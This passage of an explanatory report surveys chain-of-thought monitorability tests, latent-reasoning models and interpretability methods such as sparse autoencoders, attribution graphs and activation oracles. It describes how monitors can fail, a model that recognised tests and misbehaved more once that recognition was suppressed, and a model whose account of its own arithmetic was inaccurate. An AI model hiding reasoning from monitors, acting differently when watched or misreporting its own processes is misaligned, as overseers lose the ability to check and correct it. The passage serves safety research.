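Incomplete reasoning can still be useful if it lets a monitor predict the behaviour that matters. Measuring this does not require researchers to establish how the model really reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, with three types of test:

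- Intervention tests extend the hint test. Researchers change something in the model's task, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use something about the output that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats its scorer. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

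Some of the tests concern cheating, bias or flattery, while others use ordinary tasks in which the model does nothing wrong. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same main score, defines it as

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the hint-driven answers and leaves 80% of the others unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flagging half the answers at random scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because if only 5% of the answers were hint-driven, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

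Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models of the time were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. The clearest exception was a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is flattering the user, where monitorability was very low. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

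OpenAI also tried to get more reasoning from a model by asking it follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model could still see its earlier reasoning, and the new reasoning it wrote before replying often revealed more. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. Monitors gained less when they saw only the model's reply to the follow-up, without the new reasoning. These results are preliminary, but the method is practical because an overseer can reserve it for cases that already look suspicious.

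During reinforcement learning in two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Reinforcement learning could plausibly have made the reasoning less useful, because limits on length encourage a model to write less and the text might drift away from ordinary usage when nothing in training prevents this. OpenAI cautions that these are only two data points and that much larger runs might reduce monitorability. It has since reported a substantial drop for GPT-6 Astra.

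### The monitorability tax

OpenAI tested how a model's size affects how easy it is to monitor. It trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. In general, a small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

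OpenAI calls the disadvantage of this choice a monitorability tax. As an invented example, suppose a large model solves 70% of a set of problems by writing 1,000 tokens for each. A smaller model needs 6,000 tokens per problem to do as well, but each token takes a quarter as much computing power, so the smaller model uses 50% more in total. With that much computing power, the large model might solve 73%. OpenAI uses the term for either the extra computation or the three percentage points of lost performance.

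The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a clear outlier. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ in unfamiliar situations. The calculation also leaves out the time users spend waiting for a longer answer. OpenAI suggests that developers may still have to accept such a tax to deploy models safely where the stakes are higher.

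OpenAI acknowledges that the tests have limits. Each measures one aspect of a model's reasoning, and many kinds of misbehaviour remain untested. The situations may be unrealistic, or the model may recognise them as tests. Better-behaved models also give researchers fewer examples of misbehaviour to detect. Researchers can still test such models on ordinary tasks, but it is unclear how well the results predict whether a monitor would notice serious misbehaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that when researchers ran the published tests on Google's DiffusionGemma, the only outcome-property test among them produced no misbehaviour. On the remaining tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as a comparable Gemma model, although it wrote shorter chains of thought.

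### How a model can reason without words

All these tests require the model to write down its reasoning. A standard language model ends each forward pass with a list of numbers called its last hidden state, which the software converts into a single token before the next pass.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". For part of the reasoning, Coconut feeds the model's hidden state straight back in as the next input, without first converting it to text. Special markers switch the model between this mode and ordinary text.

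Coconut's training begins with complete written solutions. It then replaces the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, until only the answer is left in words. Each step is replaced with one or two hidden states, which Hao and colleagues call continuous thoughts. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts have no target of their own and do not have to encode the steps they replaced. Because the model does not sample tokens when it produces continuous thoughts, backpropagation can run from the answer back through all of them, which extends end-to-end training to the reasoning.

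Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model that was already old at the time. Their tasks included grade-school math and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories.

| Version of the model | Mathematics: correct answers | ProsQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
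| Continuous thoughts without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training with filler tokens instead of continuous thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

In mathematics, continuous thoughts did much better than answering directly but worse than written steps, though they used only about a third as many tokens as written steps. On the puzzles they easily beat written steps, but the version with filler tokens did almost as well, so the staged training probably explains most of that gain. Without the staged training, which started from written reasoning, continuous thoughts were no better than answering directly. At this scale, training on answers alone was not enough for the model to learn to reason without words.

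Hao and colleagues could partly read the continuous thoughts by making the model switch back to text early. In one puzzle, the most probable next category after one continuous thought was "lempus", at 33%. After two, it was "rorpus", at 87%, from a different branch of the puzzle. They interpret this as a search that keeps several routes open, whereas a written solution would have had to commit to one. The method shows what the model would have written next, which may be only part of what the hidden state contains.

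Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, do their extra reasoning between one token and the next. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with eight layers. The first two turn the input text into numbers, e. The next four form a block, R, that runs repeatedly, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The block starts from a random state s₀, and run number i computes

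sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

The block receives e on every run, so it can keep correcting its state against the input, and the random starting point matters less. After 32 runs, the text has passed through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores parameters for only eight.

During training, the number of runs varied randomly around an average of 32, so users can choose more runs for a harder problem. The loss covered only the next token, and unlike Coconut, the model needed no specialised worked solutions to learn from. It had 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests improved with more runs until it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues hoped latent reasoning would capture things that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. They also thought it wasteful to make a model compress computationally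 intensive internal reasoning into a single token after every pass. But that compression is useful to an overseer, because it limits how many dependent steps the model can take without writing anything down.

### Monitoring models that reason without words

A looped model still writes text between its loops, and that text may remain informative. Wang and colleagues varied the number of loops in two small Ouro models from ByteDance and measured monitorability on eight tasks that used cues in the input. Under stress tests, more loops lowered monitorability on some tasks but had weaker or different effects on others. Changes in the models' success rates did not explain the declines. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though these comparisons are noisier because the models' training data also differed.

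*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared a model that wrote its reasoning with two latent-reasoning models similar to Coconut, whose intermediate reasoning contained no text. All three were based on the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each answered questions with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. A monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model answered when it had no hint. A wrong hint would have made this too easy, because a model that repeats a particular wrong answer has probably taken it from the hint. Some of the original models did not use the hint, so the researchers first trained all of them to rely on it to varying degrees.

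Some monitors were language models that read either the visible text or a rough translation of the hidden states into words. Others were probes that used the activations at the answer. Ferreira and colleagues scored each monitor by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen hint-driven answer above a randomly chosen answer that the hint had not changed, so guessing would score 0.5.

In mathematics, written reasoning helped identify hint-driven answers because those answers often contradicted it. The final answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79% of hint-driven cases and 4% of the others. A monitor trained on the translated hidden states of the latent models did about as well, since many of the translations were numbers from the calculation.

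On common-sense questions, written reasoning gave monitors no advantage. A model can produce plausible support for almost any option, and the chosen option was missing from its reasoning in only 26% of the hint-driven answers, against 7% of the others. Replacing the reasoning behind hint-driven answers with reasoning from unrelated questions raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82, which supports the idea that monitors were relying on contradictions. The translated hidden states were mostly unreadable on these questions. One of the latent models had learned to make each hidden state correspond to a written step, but its built-in translator produced the same uninformative phrase every time.

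Probes were the best monitors for most tasks and models. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well a model could be monitored depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. This conclusion holds less well for unfamiliar questions. Most monitors lost little accuracy on a new set of mathematics problems, but the probe did worse on a new set of common-sense questions. Its score fell by 0.05, to 0.76, for the model with written reasoning. It fell by more for both latent models, to 0.74 for one and 0.53 for the other, which is barely better than guessing.

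The experiment covered one small base model, one kind of hint, and one behaviour that the researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Earlier work found that removing the hidden states does not reduce accuracy on tasks like the common-sense questions, so the models may not have done much reasoning in those states on these questions. The researchers also did not test what happens when training penalises the evidence that monitors use. They cite earlier work suggesting that penalising what a model writes can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

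The probes also benefited from labels that overseers often lack. Ferreira and colleagues could label the training answers as hint-driven or not because they had added the hints themselves, but nobody has labels for a kind of misbehaviour that has not yet been discovered. A general-purpose language model could read the written reasoning without any such training. It scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems, close to the probe's 0.91, but only 0.62 on the new common-sense questions, where the probe scored 0.76.

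## Case studies that reverse-engineer trained networks

A probe can detect that a model relied on a hint without showing how the hint changed the answer. To explain that, researchers have to reverse-engineer the network, which means working out its computation from its weights and activations. They have done this almost completely for some small networks that perform a single task, but they have explained only fragments of the computation in large language models.

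### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the training pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

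The loss specified only the right answers. From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the network would represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

10 → (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87)

3 → (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1)

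Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

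With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3 degrees apart, and the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than the next one. The network used five circles at once. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle. If all five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the number next to it gets about −2.

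Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network, because a regular pattern in the weights does not prove that the network uses it. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 hidden units with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This last result shows that the parts of the output the explanation left out were not helping.

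The explanation also showed that the circuit for adding angles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on the test pairs hardly changed. Scores improved only when training removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore contain most of the circuit for an ability before any behavioural test detects it.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

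Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that the networks did not all use the same method. A standard transformer used the method just described, which the researchers call the Clock. Another network differed mainly in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on the others. Because its attention was fixed, the network could not easily multiply two inputs together, as the Clock requires. It used a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

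The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 12 and 1 lies on a line through the centre, 15° clockwise from 12. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line, as does the midpoint between 5 and 8, on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on this line, and each other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on, which is like identifying a slice of pizza.

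Different sums are hard to tell apart near the centre, where the lines meet. For example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

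The weakness helped identify the algorithm, because the score for the right answer should fall as the midpoint gets closer to the centre. A formula with this property explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's outputs on a single circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Both complete networks got every sum right, so testing only their answers could not have distinguished them.

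Many of the other networks were harder to explain. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two, three or four layers. Zhong and colleagues used a strict definition of a circle, so some of the remaining networks may have used distorted versions of the same methods. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later analysis.

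How different these algorithms are depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits. But an auditor who searched a network specifically for the Clock's multiplications could miss the Pizza algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the trigonometric method in networks that produce their answers as images.

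A network that looks unintelligible may have an explanation that nobody has yet thought to look for. Earlier researchers analysed networks trained on modular multiplication with the same mathematical tools as for addition, and found a dense mixture of frequencies with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the apparent lack of structure came from the tools. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Reorganising the numbers by exponent revealed a simple structure.

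### Splitting activations into features

Language models perform many tasks, and nobody can list all their possible inputs. Superposition makes them even harder to reverse-engineer, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore began looking for parts that are easier to interpret than individual units, mainly with sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It works in two steps. An encoder converts the activations x into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, multiplies the direction by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to produce a copy of x. In the simplest version, training minimises

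(squared difference between x and its copy) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second encourages the autoencoder to use few features, and λ sets how much this matters.

Suppose a model has two units with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly by using the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or by using the third direction alone with a strength of 5, which has a lower penalty. Researchers then read passages in which the third direction is active. If most are in French, they label the direction "French".

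Sparse autoencoders have found many features that people can recognise. But they are trained to produce short descriptions of the activations, which may not match the parts that the model actually uses. For real models, nobody has a list of the true features to check against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead created artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a more favourable structure, but the result shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features even when a complete list exists.

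### Tracing an answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Features are more useful when researchers know how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied these interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to a single output. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method.

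The first step is to build a replacement model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and other layers that process the information at each token. Lindsey and colleagues trained a network with 30 million features to imitate the second kind of layer. Only a few features are active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder.

The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms to correct for its differences from the original model. They also copy the original's attention patterns without trying to explain them. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, and remove the unimportant connections. Finally, they group related features by hand and label them. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or activate groups of features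 in the original and check whether its output changes as predicted.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state internally without including it in its output. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the mechanism.

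Another prompt was 36 + 59. The model used two paths at the same time. One approximated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the original answer showed the two parallel paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. An auditor who asks a model how it works may therefore get an inaccurate account. The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example does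 not show that reasoning written before an answer fails to guide the calculation.

The rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also applied outside arithmetic. In a list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering implies a starting point of 1959, which gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same feature was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Testing only arithmetic prompts would not have revealed that the model also used the circuit for citations.

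Attribution graphs can also help explain the results of hint tests. In one example, the model was given a suggested answer to a mathematics problem. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from this answer to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it, although the written solution looked like an ordinary calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can miss explanations that depend on why the model attended to a particular word. This happened with a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", where one crucial interaction seemed to run through attention.

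The experiments that check a graph have limits too. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. This is good evidence that those features can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how much they matter at normal strength.

### When simpler tools did better

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, they ought to help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the task of detecting harmful requests. They compared features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which classifies a request using a weighted sum of all the model's activations. They trained both on about 4,000 examples, some containing jailbreaks, and tested them on different kinds of requests and on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

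The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on requests similar to those in training but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

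Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it did worse on the unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the originals. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent. The model may also not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a probe could succeed by combining many concepts. They could not tell which explanation was right, but the autoencoder was no more useful for this task under either one.

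The autoencoder features helped the team notice a problem in the data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in superficial ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a classifier could have learned these differences instead of the intended one. The team corrected the formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could produce similar insights.

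Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still expected them to be useful for investigating strange behaviour. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it may have an advantage when auditors do not know what they are looking for. The comparison on harmful requests could not measure this advantage, because the researchers had already chosen what to look for.

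The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, it proposed instead to focus on specific safety problems and to measure progress with tasks that have objective results. It regretted having spent much of 2024 making autoencoders copy activations more accurately, because nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful.

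One audit examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also good at recognising them as tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could therefore tell that the original result was misleading without a full account of how the model recognised tests.

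Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and was the main researcher on the modular addition study, had already moved away from complete reverse engineering. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he discussed a more modest aim of identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to cover the gaps. This could be enough for common failures, but it offers less protection if the missing concepts are the ones that matter.

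*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new approach will reward any method that beats simple ones on a benchmark, whether or not it improves understanding. The objection has some force, because the modular addition study would have scored poorly if judged by whether it improved addition. But the opposite danger is that researchers spend years improving a measure of understanding that turns out to predict little, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Practical tasks are more useful for choosing tools for today's audits than for deciding which basic research might produce better tools.

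### Models that answer questions about activations

A newer approach trains one language model to describe what is happening inside another. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to accept activations and a question in ordinary language as input. An auditor can ask about the other model's goals without first building a dictionary of features or tracing a circuit.

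The training combines several tasks. In some, the oracle answers conversational questions about the activations or makes yes-or-no classifications. In another, it receives the activations from part of a passage and predicts the text that came before or after. This task needs no human labels, because the passage contains the answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could handle questions quite different from those they were trained on, and that adding more varied tasks improved them.

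One demonstration used a model trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it had to get the user to guess the secret word "tree" without using the word itself. The oracle identified both the aim and the word from the model's activations. This is a useful test because the researchers knew the secret and the model's output did not state it.

The oracle might still have found the answer using only information that was already in the text. Activations contain a great deal of information about the surrounding words. If an oracle can reconstruct clues about leaves and branches, it can guess "tree" the same way a human player would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes the method hard to evaluate. An auditor who already has the transcript gains little from an oracle that reconstructs it. A fair test should compare the oracle with an ordinary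 language model that reads the same text, and include questions that cannot be answered from the text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also proposes training changes, including better conversational data, activations from several layers and tokens at once, and text written by the model under study. The paper presents these as partial improvements and says the largest gains will probably come from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

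An oracle, like the reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined for their diamond vault, may be wrong about questions that people can't check. It is also a neural network trained end to end, so an auditor who uses it is relying on a second opaque system. Its answers are most useful as leads, which the auditor can test by changing the activations and observing what the original model does.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

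In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and their colleagues look for concepts that a model could express even if it has not written them down. They compare these concepts to the contents of a "global workspace". According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic.

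The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here shows how much each possible output would change if an activation changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

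Suppose a small push along one direction in the activations raises the score for the word "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts. The average is 2, so the lens would associate the direction with spiders. If a push along another direction changes the score by +3, −3 and 0, the average is 0 and the lens would show no association, even though the push had a strong effect in two of the three contexts. Averaging helps isolate a stable meaning, but it could hide a mechanism that works differently in different contexts.

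The lens has an advantage over an ordinary probe because it measures effects on the output, whereas a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. According to MindBlog, the J-space also had all five properties the researchers sought in a workspace. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic's report changed during their discussions, partly in response to their questions.

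For an auditor, whether this resembles a conscious mind matters less than whether the lens reveals reasoning that the model leaves out of its text. The lens may reveal such reasoning when it involves concepts the model could easily name. But if the workspace theory is right, most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. The approximate path in 36 + 59 might be an example of such processing, since the model used it and then described a different method.

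### What a clean inspection is worth

When researchers change a feature and the output changes as they predicted, even one careful example is good evidence that a mechanism exists and affects that output. The Dallas experiment, for instance, shows that language models can combine facts internally as well as recall answers. It doesn't show how often they combine facts, or which other mechanisms contributed to the output.

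An auditor usually needs evidence that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Nanda and colleagues could come close to this for modular addition because they could check all 12,769 inputs and remove from the network everything their explanation left out. In a language model, a harmful circuit might be active only on prompts nobody has tried, or it might lie in the part of the computation that the replacement model fails to reproduce.

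A clean inspection may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 10% of models contain a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection detects it in a quarter of those models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a dangerous mechanism only from 10% to 7.7%. If the inspection detected 95% of such mechanisms, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues judge their own method similarly, writing that there is a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing should reduce suspicion only modestly.

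Blind audits can measure how often auditors find planted flaws, but unfamiliar mechanisms may be harder to find. The researchers who traced the Dallas prompt knew that the missing step was Texas and could recognise the relevant features. By contrast, researchers studying modular multiplication could inspect the whole network but still missed a simple algorithm until they found the right way to organise the numbers. Some researchers now hope to make mechanisms easier to find by changing the networks, for example by training them with most weights set to zero.

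## Networks designed or trained to be readable

Unlike inspecting a finished network, restricting a network's design or training to make it easier to read can worsen its performance, because the restriction also rules out arrangements that might have scored better. The drawback ranges from almost nothing on some tables of data to a thousandfold increase in computing power for some language models.

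### When a simple model is just as accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models people can read, instead of training an opaque model and then a second one to explain it. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, or there would be no need for the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even when the second model's predictions match, it can mislead because it may use different information. The first model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record alone, while the second reproduces its predictions using race, which is correlated with both.

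Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of previous offences. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one that added up separate effects, like the later pneumonia model, won a prize.

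Her best-known example is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- If the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. But the comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Her better evidence comes from studies where standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no more accurately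 than readable ones.

An algorithm found the rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm includes an extra rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best rules can take impossibly long in the worst case, but the algorithm took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin also suggests why accurate simple models might be common. Limited data often allows many different models to perform almost equally well, and a large, varied set of them probably includes a simple one. This helps auditors because developers can choose the readable model, although it can also be a problem for auditors that very different networks earn the same score.

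The argument is weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. They show which parts matched, but a deep network still computes the resemblance, and how it does so remains hard to read. Concept bottleneck models lost accuracy on birds but not on knee X-rays. Open-ended language tasks have no table of meaningful columns to start from, and nobody has found a short list of rules that would let a program hold a conversation.

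Rudin was writing mostly about decisions based on tables of data, which include many important ones. She considers banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems easy to justify, since it would show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model would lose in each case.

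### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each unit had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

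To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task, measuring size by the number of nonzero weights the circuit used. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation, so that those units carried no information about the particular input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

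Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with ordinary (dense) models that had the same loss on their training data, to rule out the possibility that sparse models have smaller circuits just because they are worse at Python. The sparse models' circuits were still about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the model had no adequate substitute elsewhere.

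One of these circuits closes strings. Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of opening mark, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text.

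Suppose, with simplified numbers, that a program contains the tokens "print", an opening double quotation mark, "hello" and "world". The detector gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the head attends to the second token. The classifier's value there is 1, so the model writes a double quotation mark. If the opening mark were single, the classifier's value would be −1 and the model would write a single mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore close a long enough nested list as if it were not nested. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit led the researchers to a failure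 before anyone had tested for it, which is what auditors hope to get from a readable circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study in detail because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Even the units that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some units had the same meaning throughout the training data. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and they accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

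### What sparse models cost

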